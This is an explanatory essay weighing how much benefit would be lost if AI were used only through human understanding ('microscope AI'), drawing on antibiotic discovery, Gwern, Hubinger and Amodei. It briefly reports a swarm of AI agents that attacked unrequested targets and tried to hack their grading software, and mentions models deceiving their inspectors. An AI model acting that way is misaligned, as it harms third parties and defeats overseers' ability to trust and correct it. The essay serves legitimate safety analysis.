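# The cost of limiting AI's benefits to what humans can understand

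## What it means to use AI only through human understanding

Microscope AI is a proposal for benefiting from advanced AI without letting AI systems act in the world. People train a model to predict something, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. The proposal comes from AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm. The usual objection is that a society that kept to the proposal might give up most of what AI could offer, because people learn slowly and much of what they want from advanced AI is for it to do work.

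Chemists have two ways to use a model that predicts which molecules kill a bacterium. They can run it on a catalogue of compounds and test whatever scores highest, or they can study the model until they know which features of a molecule its predictions depend on, and design drugs with that knowledge.

Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, measured whether each of 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a neural network on the results and used it to score 6,111 molecules that drug developers had already investigated for human diseases. Of the 99 top-scoring molecules that were new to the network, 51 stopped the bacterium from growing, compared with about one in twenty compounds in the first screen, which the team did without a model. One of the 51 was halicin, until then a candidate for treating diabetes,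 which proved effective against two kinds of infection in mice. The network was trained only on whether a molecule stops growth, so its scores gave no indication of how halicin works. The team later found in the laboratory that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, part of a gradient that cells need to store energy.

Wong and colleagues later used AI in a way that chemists could partly understand. The research summary *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023) describes how they used a neural network to identify the chemical substructures that underlie antibiotic activity across more than 12 million compounds, and so found a new class of antibiotics that works against *Staphylococcus aureus*. A chemist can draw a substructure and reason about it, but it shows only which part of the molecule matters, not why the bacterium dies. To help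 explain that, Wong cited further evidence in the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* that the compounds disrupt the same kind of gradient as halicin.

### How microscope AI works

Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not write the rules the network follows. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions are good, and developers almost never know what mechanism results. Microscope AI depends entirely on interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what a trained model represents and computes internally.

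The procedure starts with training an ordinary predictor on data about whatever people want to understand. Researchers then inspect the trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this inspection into taking the network apart, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Even the first step is hard, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The methods researchers find may also look nothing like the ones people use. A person would do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) by carrying, but one small network learned to do it using Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

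The next step is to turn a finding about the model into a finding about the world. This can work because a good predictor has picked up regularities in its data, so people who understand how it makes predictions also learn something about what it predicts. Finally, people decide what to do with that knowledge.

In *Glyph* (2026), researchers extracted concepts from a model of clinical data and kept those associated with future disease. They counted a concept as interpretable if its description passed a discrimination test with at least 75% accuracy, and 88.6% of the concepts drawn from radiology reports did. The researchers had expected a high rate because the reports already describe clinical findings in words. Being able to name a concept also doesn't mean knowing why it is associated with a disease. As of early 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that most scientists could not use microscope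 AI at all, because few combine skills in machine learning and interpretability with enough knowledge of the subject to see which patterns are new.

The idea became known through Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up Olah's thinking in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah called it pretty accurate. Olah credited the term "microscope AI" to his colleague Nick Cammarata and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

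*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) is about human thought more than safety. It contrasts outsourcing cognition to a machine with using the machine to change how people think. Its example is a font design tool built on a network that was trained on more than 50,000 fonts and learned to describe any letter with 40 numbers in place of 4,096 pixels. The tool's "bolding" operation is the average of these numbers for some bold fonts minus the average for some fonts that aren't bold. Adding that difference to a new font makes it bolder in roughly the way a professional would. Simply thickening every stroke of a capital A fills in its hole, but the network moves the crossbar down to keep the hole open, which makes the letter easier to read. A designer can notice this and adopt the principle. But Carter and Nielsen admit that the principle is only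 implicit in the model, so people can apply it through the tool without ever stating it, and someone still has to examine the results to learn it.

Olah uses Google Translate to show how a microscope differs from other systems that don't take actions. People who type in a sentence and read the translation are using a tool for its output. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate has implicitly picked up. Its users would learn about languages, even if they never translated a sentence with it.

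An agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Supporters of microscope AI think agents are more dangerous because, if training has left an agent with the wrong goal, the first sign may be a harmful action. A model that people only inspect takes no actions, so an error in it can do damage only if a person acts on it, and that person has some chance of catching it first.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds a safeguard. While people train the predictor, they also use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't optimising, that is, searching for whatever would best achieve some objective. They would try to make sure that the model has no internal objective, and stop if they found one, whereas developers of an agent have to make sure that its objective is the right one. Hubinger thinks this avoids many of the worst problems,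 but he acknowledges two large gaps. A model of the world that can answer "what is the best action for this person in this situation?" probably has to optimise to do so, so it may be impossible to separate predicting from optimising. Even if the two can be separated, the tools have to detect optimisation before the model becomes able to deceive its inspectors. Supporters can reasonably claim that a microscope is safer than an agent, but not that it is safe just because nobody lets it act.

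*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* allows people to use the insights extracted from a model "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". In the automated case, software could read knowledge out of one model and feed it to another system without any human understanding it. So microscope AI does not strictly entail the understanding requirement, our term for the rule that people may use AI-derived knowledge only once some human can explain why it holds. Hubinger's 2020 version comes closer, since there the understanding serves to guide human decisions. The requirement can also be met without microscope AI. Stokes and colleagues met it for the drug halicin by experimenting on bacteria to explain how it works, without interpreting their network.

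### Understanding, checking and approving

People who discuss keeping humans in charge of AI often treat three different rules as one. The understanding requirement allows people to use a result only if somebody can explain it. The checking requirement allows them to use a result once they have tested or verified it, even if nobody can explain it. An approval rule requires somebody with authority to say yes, but doesn't specify what that person needs to know first.

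These requirements differ in what they allow. In a second search, Stokes and colleagues scored more than 107 million molecules, tested 23 of the promising ones, and found that eight had antibacterial activity. Suppose a laboratory must decide which of the 23 may go forward as candidate drugs. Under the approval requirement, all 23 may, if the head of the laboratory signs the list before the tests come back. Under the checking requirement, only the eight that passed may. Under the understanding requirement, none may go forward on those tests alone, and each of the eight has to wait until someone works out how it kills bacteria.

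Medicine already follows something like the checking requirement. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works. Approval rules are also in use. *CellDX AI Autopilot* (2026) describes a platform where an AI agent trains classifiers for pathology images and guides the user through deploying them, but cannot deploy one without the user's approval. The user reviews the classifier's performance first, so some checking takes place. At deployment, the platform reports the classifier's name, performance, organ and tags, but not its internal design. A pathologist can follow this whole procedure without knowing why the classifier labels a given slide cancerous.

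Interpretability can also be useful under the weaker rules. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) discusses methods that help clinicians and other users decide when to trust or override a model's output. A doctor who learns from such a method that the model's confidence in an answer is low can better decide whether to approve the answer, even though the doctor still can't explain it.

The understanding requirement is less clear than its wording suggests about what counts as using a result, and the answer affects how much benefit is lost. Halicin ranked 89th in the network's list, and the team tested it on *E. coli* without first having to explain its rank. A strict reading of the rule would forbid even that test, because the team used an unexplained ranking to choose its experiments. A looser reading would let researchers use unexplained scores to guide their work and require understanding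 only before someone relies on the finding, say by giving the drug to patients. The team would have lost its high hit rate under the strict reading, but only the time it took to find the mechanism under the looser one.

As defined here, the requirement is that people understand the knowledge behind a system's decisions, but they don't have to understand each decision. If people extract a principle from a model, explain it, and write it into ordinary software, that software meets the requirement and can presumably run a million times without supervision. Hubinger has something like this in mind when he suggests that microscope AI might give people the knowledge to build other systems safely. The requirement excludes running the original model for its answers when nobody can say why they are right.

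### The cost and its baseline

Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. Here it is the benefit that AI would bring without the understanding requirement, minus the benefit that it brings with it:

*C* = *B*(without the rule) − *B*(with the rule)

The model has to be the same in both terms so that any difference between them comes from the rule. Comparing a microscope with an agent would mix up two effects, because Microscope AI changes both what people train (a predictor instead of an agent) and how they use it. For the antibiotic network, *C* consists of drugs that arrive late because patients wait while somebody works out the mechanism, and drugs that never arrive because nobody works it out.

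*C* can be negative only if people left free of the rule would study their models too little or rely on things they shouldn't, as many who favour the rule suspect. People without the rule can still study their models as much as they like, so the rule only takes options away, and people who always chose well could never gain from it.

The cost of the rule depends on what the restricted model is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth 100 without the rule and 30 with it. The opportunity cost of the rule is then 70. If the alternative is having no advanced AI, valued at zero, the restricted model is a gain of 30. Or suppose the unrestricted model is unsafe, with a one in ten chance of a disaster worth −1,000 and a nine in ten chance of the full 100. Its expected value is then 90 − 100 = −10, so the restricted model is better by 40, provided that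 the rule really removes the danger. The restricted model is the same in every case, so people who disagree about whether the requirement is worthwhile may agree on every fact about it but have different alternatives in mind.

Hubinger gives a reason not to judge the rule only against having no advanced AI, a comparison that favors it. Doing nothing is safe in the sense that it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it leaves the world as it would have been anyway, with other people's AI in it. He therefore also asks whether a proposal is performance competitive, meaning that the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Olah himself doubts that microscopes would be competitive. The more benefit people forgo under the rule, the more a company or a government gains by dropping it while others keep it.

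There are broadly three views on how much would be lost by using AI only through human understanding, and whether to accept that loss. The first is that most of the value would be lost, because so much of it comes from AI systems doing the work themselves, faster and in greater quantity than people could ever study it. The second is that little would be lost, because other bottlenecks already limit progress. For example, *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*, a review, notes that computer screening can do in days what used to take months or even years, yet counts only 29 new antibiotics authorised since 2010. The third, which Heidari and Mohseni defend for science, is that the loss is real and worth accepting, because people who cannot explain what they depend on also cannot challenge or correct it.

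## The case that most of the value would be lost

The argument that the understanding requirement would forfeit most of what AI could offer has three premises, which its supporters seldom state together:

1. The learning premise: much of what capable models know is beyond people, or slow for them to learn.
2. The volume premise: much of the value lies in decisions too numerous, too fast or too cheap for a person to make.
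3. The delivery premise: without the rule, people would actually receive that value.

The learning and volume premises describe separate losses. A hospital might be unable to understand the model's reasons for a single decision, or it might have a million decisions to make, each of which a nurse could explain in a minute. The argument also depends on the delivery premise, because the rule can't cause the loss of a benefit that would never have arrived. If all three premises are true, much of the value would be lost, but someone would still have to show that the loss is more than half of the total.

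Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, relies mainly on volume, as does Hubinger when he lists what microscope AI would fail to provide. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), relies on volume and delivery. Olah comes closest to holding the learning premise. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says he expects the concepts inside models to become easier to recognise as models approach human ability, and then to stay crisp but become "quite alien". Even for models that people can understand, he imagines translating the whole network into readable code that might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. People could understand that code in principle and still need years to read it. This is conjecture, and experiments would have to show how much people actually learn from models. None of the four tries to measure the share of value lost.

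### Why a system that acts does better than one that informs

Gwern, an essayist who publishes under that name, was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself. The understanding requirement is stricter than Karnofsky's proposal, since few drivers know why a route is fastest. A system under that requirement also loses whatever a tool loses by waiting for a person, unless people have already turned its knowledge into software that runs by itself.

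Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a process gets when only some of its steps speed up. If a person's part takes a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern gives the example of a stock-trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. As the AI improves, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so a company gains more and more by removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in other ways.

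People can also stop adding anything. In advanced chess, where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and the human's job has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Gwern concludes that relying on tools is a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who use agents will outcompete those who don't.

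Gwern's examples of chess, trading and drone warfare are all contests, which limits what they show about lost value. A trader who is slower than rivals loses money to them, but if every trader had to slow down equally, much of that money would go to someone else rather than be lost. Gwern also mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that took account of the later effects of its recommendations. The new system's lead developer called this the largest single launch improvement in two years. The change was an improvement for YouTube, but it may not have made viewers better off. These cases are good evidence that people will be tempted to break the rule, but weaker evidence that society would lose most of the benefit by keeping it.

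Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always imitate a tool by only reporting its answer, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool at any task, and better wherever acting helps. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful.

Much of the advantage comes from choosing what to learn from. Suppose a drug starts to work at some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and a model has to locate this dose to within a thousandth. The model needs on the order of a thousand tests if the doses are random, but only about ten if it can choose them, because it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the midpoint. Gwern cites a theoretical result that, in a toy problem, choosing the examples cuts the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

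Gwern argues that AI systems can usefully make choices at every level, including which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and which experiments to run in the world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that appeared in none of those records. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a model trained only on that data could not learn to grip. Gwern admits that systems that make such choices are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. He calls reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

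Most of these choices are compatible with the understanding requirement. A network that chooses which part of an image to look at doesn't affect the outside world, and researchers can inspect it afterwards. AlphaGo played against itself inside a computer. Large language models gained much of their ability by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing their own data. On a strict reading, the rule excludes learning from experiments when nobody can follow the reasons for them. A system that designs a chemical test for unexplained reasons, runs it, and uses the result to design the next test would have to stop until its chemists understood why it chose each one.

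Olah mostly agrees with Gwern that agents will be more competitive, at least by default, which is why he has doubts about microscopes. He puts most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere, above all in auditing, where developers inspect a model before release and discard it if it has learned the wrong thing. Auditing gives up much less of the value, because a model that passes can still act. But Olah denies that people have to build agents. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* explains that, in his view, agents are the default because many people who think about AGI see them as the shortest path to it. Much better interpretability tools might open another path, and so might a machine-learning field that cared more about understanding its models.

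### What people could still do with a microscope

Hubinger also considers training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the proposed system without losing that lead. He expects that developers can train powerful predictors competitively, but leaves open how many resources it will take to extract what the predictors have learned, since that depends on the interpretability tools. On performance, he asks whether better human understanding is enough without any AI agents, which he calls perhaps the biggest question mark over microscope AI.

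Fine motor control is probably out of reach for microscope AI. A robot hand lifting an egg adjusts its grip many times a second, and nobody can do that by consulting an explanation. Microscope AI also wouldn't help with low-level decisions that are so numerous that hiring people to make them would be too expensive. Knowing whether one email is spam is worth a fraction of a cent, so no company will pay a person to think about it, however well that person understands spam.

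Hubinger replies that these may not be the jobs that matter. If people mainly want AGI for big-picture decisions, such as running a company or doing AI research, there are few decisions and each is worth a lot, so paying a human to make them costs little by comparison. Customers may even pay extra for a human decision-maker, because other people find it easier to negotiate and work with one.

Hubinger hopes people could use the knowledge they get from a microscope to build other systems, and those systems might do the work that a microscope can't. An engineer who learned from a network how a grip should tighten as an object slips could write that into a robot hand's controller, and the hand would then adjust its grip without anyone watching. Where this works, the number of decisions no longer matters, so the volume premise depends partly on the learning premise. Value is still lost where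 the knowledge is too intricate to write down, or where cases vary so much that only a general model can handle them. Hubinger doesn't estimate how much of the work is like that.

In 2020 he gave AI research as an example of a job that comes down to a small number of good decisions. That example has since become harder to defend. Amodei reports in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A head of research may still make only a few decisions about what to study, and a microscope could inform those. But much of what the companies get from their models is the code itself, which contains far more small choices than any head of research could make.

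Code is an easy case for the understanding requirement because people can read it, but doing so takes time. If explaining code takes a third as long as writing it, programmers who leave all the writing to AI and still explain everything can at most triple their output. Automated tests, which would satisfy the checking requirement, could raise that limit. Amodei's claim is also limited as evidence, because he is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells such models, and because the share of code that AI writes is not the share of value it creates.

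Using large numbers of agents has also gone badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The incident supports the volume premise in one respect, since people clearly weren't following what each agent did and why. It also counts against the delivery premise, because when people don't follow the agents' work, the result may not be what they wanted.

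### What Amodei thought was at stake

*Machines of Loving Grace* describes what powerful AI might achieve if everything goes right. Amodei thought in 2024 that such AI could arrive as early as 2026. He meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. If people had to understand all of that work, and understanding it took a tenth as long as it would take a person to do it, a million people would have to work on understanding it full time.

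His central forecast is a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The results he imagines include cutting cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and extending the human lifespan to about 150 years. He warns repeatedly that these are guesses.

Amodei expects this progress to come from AI that acts as a "virtual biologist", designing experiments, running them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods of measurement. He says the most common misconception about AI in biology is that it would only analyse data. Microscope AI would help little with this experimental work, because it contains only what its data already showed.

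Amodei's conclusion conflicts with the understanding requirement more than his reasons for it do. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that better thinkers would have realised this sooner. Yet once somebody has the idea, other biologists can follow it, and the profession could surely absorb ten such ideas a year. Much of this value might therefore survive under the looser reading of the rule, though far less would survive under the strict reading, which would cover even the thousands of experiments that lead nowhere.

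Amodei himself lists five things that would hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
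- Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of these limits.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. But he thinks intelligence would make it possible to get around most of the limits over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slow experiments on animals. People who think we would lose little under the rule because of existing bottlenecks expect those limits to be much harder to get around.

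Amodei's later essays put more conditions on the delivery premise. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and turns to the risks themselves. By September 2026 he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he now called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because OpenAI's swarm had shown what misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He thought that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger.

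Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He proposes laws with speed limits instead. He also says that whether developers keep control of a model depends partly on how well they can see inside it. But his proposal would delay the benefits, whereas the understanding requirement would also exclude results that nobody ever manages to explain. Someone can consistently support his slowdown and think the understanding requirement would sacrifice far too much.

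### When rivals do not keep the rule

If every company kept the rule, each would lose the revenue from the benefits it could no longer sell. A company that kept it alone would also lose customers to the others. Suppose two companies would earn 50 each if both sold agents and 15 each if both kept the rule. A company that kept the rule alone might earn 5 while its rival earned 90. Each company then earns more by dropping the rule, whatever the other does. It earns 90 instead of 15 if the other keeps the rule, and 50 instead of 5 if the other drops it. These numbers are invented, but the same incentives exist in any market where customers strongly prefer agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, says companies try to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

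If only one company follows the rule, it also gains less safety, because its rivals' agents are still in use. It may fall further behind those rivals over time. Revenue pays for the next model, and if AI now speeds up AI research, a company that has to understand each AI contribution before using it will improve its models more slowly.

In 2026, a leading AI company offered to give up little on its own, even for a restriction much milder than limiting AI to what humans can understand. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a commitment from the second part of Amodei's essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, compares this to driving at 85 km/h instead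 of 90 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step. He also says Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead, so it might accept a longer wait. Limiting AI to what humans understand could require longer waits, since working out why a single drug kills bacteria can take more than 14 days.

Amodei's other steps depend on companies and governments acting together. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China. Amodei himself argues that any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express'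 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Olah described a situation in which the loss from the rule might still be tolerable. If interpretability tools were really good, and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest, that coalition could use only microscope AI for quite some time. If it used that time to work out how to make agents safe, people would get the benefits of agents later instead of losing them for good.

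How long a lead lasts depends on how much the rule slows the leader. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and, under the rule, advances at a fraction *r* of its rivals' pace. The gap then shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, and the lead lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months. A one-year lead would last two years if the leader moved at half its rivals' pace, but only about 17 months if it moved at 30%. So if the rule does forfeit most of what AI adds to research, a lead gives the leader little time.

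In September 2026 Alberto judged that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominated progress at the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. If that is right, neither company has a strong lead over the other, and Olah's condition could hold only if the two acted as one coalition. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to the pace of AI, but he notes that some ways of doing this are legally difficult and would need government support.

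## The case that existing bottlenecks make the loss small

The delivery premise is that people would receive the benefits of AI if nobody had to understand its results first. People who expect little loss from requiring understanding reject that premise. They argue that an extra limit causes no loss while some other limit is tighter, and that research and medicine already have tighter limits.

### Binding and slack constraints

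Suppose a laboratory can test ten candidate drugs a month and an AI model sends it a thousand. Testing is the binding constraint, the limit that currently holds progress back, so doubling the number of candidates wouldn't get any more drugs tested. Now suppose the laboratory adopts the strict reading of the rule, so that its chemists have to explain why a candidate looks promising before anyone tests it, and they can explain twenty a month. They will never get to the other 980, but the laboratory will still test ten drugs a month, as it did before.

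When every candidate has to pass through every step, the slowest step sets the pace:

*output* = min(*proposed*, *explained*, *tested*)

The rule adds a step, human understanding, which lowers output only if it is slower than both of the other steps. So defenders of the rule only need to show that people can keep up with the slower of those two steps, which may be very slow, rather than with AI.

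This reply has two versions, which people often conflate. In one, experiments, clinical trials and institutions limit progress and human understanding does not, as in the laboratory above. In the other, human understanding is already the limit. Suppose the chemists can explain only five candidates a month and would never test one they couldn't explain. A rule against testing unexplained candidates would change nothing, because they would already be testing only those five.

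Both versions imply that the loss from the rule is small, but they can't both be true of the same laboratory at the same time. If testing is the bottleneck, more equipment will speed up research and faster explanations won't, and the reverse holds if understanding is the bottleneck. Evidence that a field is short of experiments therefore counts against the claim that it is mainly short of understanding.

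### If experiments and institutions are the limit

DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks what would hold science back if thinking became cheap. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. He assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that a person can do with a computer, and argues that four things would still be scarce:

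- Selection means deciding which questions and proposals deserve further attention.
- Physical access means getting to run the experiment or make the observation.
- Validation means working out which claims the evidence supports, and how strongly.
- Institutional choice means deciding whether those claims justify action, and who answers for the decision.

He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Scientists then have to connect the measurements to calibration records, processing history and the models' assumptions before they can call a composition a success. The project leader may still have to choose between the candidate that would teach them most and the one that matters most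 to an urgent mission. On the looser reading, the understanding requirement would add little burden to this campaign, since a team can study two compositions closely.

DeBardeleben raises the serious objection that if AI can do all this reasoning, it should also make selection and validation easier, because both involve reasoning. He answers that some tasks depend on things reasoning can't supply, such as the result of a measurement nobody has made, or the authority and public legitimacy that only an institution can provide.

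This is a good answer for physical access and institutional choice, but a weaker one for selection and for the part of validation that involves analysing existing measurements. DeBardeleben notes that automated ranking of hypotheses is still far from reliable, but that could change. Institutional choice also gives little support to the understanding requirement. Someone has to be answerable for a decision, but an approval rule can ensure that without requiring anyone to explain the result.

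DeBardeleben also expects agents to produce claims faster than scientists can check them, so people will be able to review only a small fraction. If he is right, human attention and instrument time will both be scarce, and a laboratory that can explain twice as many candidates as it can test may be unusual.

Computing shows how speeding up one step can leave the whole process nearly as slow as before. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than they did in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

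But deciding which hypothesis to test is thinking, and a capable enough AI might do it. So the example suggests that something other than computing power limits research, but it is weaker evidence that AI can't help with that limit. Charles Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate economic growth. He expects the large gains to come late, because machines must first take over the vast majority of "weak links", the necessary tasks that limit everything else.

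Drug development is a stronger case, because much of it happens in bodies and laboratories. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) accept that AI has already transformed some parts of discovery, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but warn that experiments and clinical trials may keep overall productivity gains small for a long time. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) described daily difficulties that often had less to do with reasoning than with maintaining the physical conditions their experiments need. These are informed judgements about where the limit lies, though, and neither source measures how much human understanding a field has to spare.

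Even where testing is clearly the bottleneck, the rule can still cause a large loss, because it may change which candidates get tested, and choosing them well matters more when tests are scarce. At the hit rates from the halicin study, a laboratory with ten tests a month would find about five active compounds a month with the network's ranking and one every two months without it. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different collections of compounds. But if the chemists can't use a ranking until they can explain it, the laboratory could run just as many tests and find far fewer drugs.

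Explaining a result can also use up scarce laboratory capacity, since it may take more experiments, as it did for halicin. If a laboratory can run ten tests a month and uses four to explain its successes, it has six left for new candidates.

Defenders can avoid much of this loss by adopting the looser reading, which requires an explanation only before anyone relies on the result. If that means before general use rather than before trials, researchers can look for the mechanism while the trials run. A two-year search adds no delay if the trials take six years. The rule would then delay only drugs whose mechanism takes longer to find than the trials take, but it would still block any that nobody ever explains.

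### When the bottleneck moves

Experiments may also stop being the bottleneck, because AI can speed them up. Suppose robots allow the laboratory to test 500 candidates a month, while its chemists can still explain only 20. Under the strict rule, the laboratory would test only 20. The rule used to prevent no tests, but now it would prevent 480 a month.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes how this could happen. In some fields, software can already order an experiment, receive the result and decide what to try next, which makes experiments "programmable services". The paper predicts that how much AI speeds up a field will depend on how well the field can remove its validation bottlenecks. Its model for other fields is theoretical computer science, where automatic proof checkers have greatly reduced the work of validation.

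Speeding up routine work can quickly turn understanding from a minor step in research into the main one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers a case in which about 90% of scientific labour is routine execution and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, and it calls a tenfold speed-up of the routine work plausible. A project that took 100 days would then take 19, with nine days of routine work and ten of insight.

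Suppose an AI system could also do the ten days of thinking in one day if no human had to follow it. Before the routine work sped up, this would have shortened the project from 100 days to 91, so requiring a human to do the thinking would have added little time. Afterwards, it would shorten the project from 19 days to 10, so the same requirement would nearly double the time.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* attributes the remaining delay to the logic of discovery, since each breakthrough depends on understanding the results of the one before. That is a good reason to think some steps have to wait for others, but it doesn't show that a human has to do the understanding. An AI that understood each result faster could start on the next one sooner.

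Defenders reasonably answer that many physical steps won't speed up much. DeBardeleben thinks laboratories where agents propose, run and analyse experiments are most useful when people can standardise the specimens, procedures and instruments. They help less in fields that depend on unique observations, field campaigns or large facilities. A telescope has a limited number of dark hours, and a trial measuring five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. Economic models of weak links also suggest that experiment-heavy fields could stay slow even with extremely capable AI.

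The argument that slow experiments limit progress supports a low estimate of the loss only in fields where that is true, and only while the experiments stay slow. It can't support a permanent rule for every field. Progress in mathematics and much of software doesn't have to wait for physical experiments.

### If human understanding is already the limit

Benjamin Jones, another economist, has gathered evidence that the need to learn existing knowledge holds researchers back. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) starts from the fact that each generation of inventors has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and there is more to learn each time. Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Inventors can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years to invent. They can also specialise more narrowly, but then they need colleagues who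 know the rest.

Jones looked for these responses in US patents granted between 1975 and 1999:

- The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.
- The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. To avoid counting people who had patented before the records began, he included only those who first appeared after 1985, aged between 25 and 35.
- Specialisation rose by about 6% per decade. He measured this by how often people who invented alone switched to a different technical field for their next patent, which became less common.

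The evidence on age is the weakest of these. Jones found birth dates for only about 56,000 of the 224,000 inventors he looked up, and they were not a random sample. Patents are also an imperfect record of learning. For example, teams might have grown partly because it became easier to work with people far away.

Benjamin Jones also compared fields by estimating how much earlier knowledge a patent rests on. He counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields where this chain of citations was longer, teams were larger and lone inventors switched fields less. Yet in 31 of 36 fields, inventors were 29 on average at their first patent, whether they worked on nuclear technology or furniture. This is surprising if some fields take much longer to learn. His explanation is that few people would enter a field that demanded many extra years of study for the same income. So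 inventors in fields with more to learn study for about as long as everyone else, but each masters a smaller part of the field.

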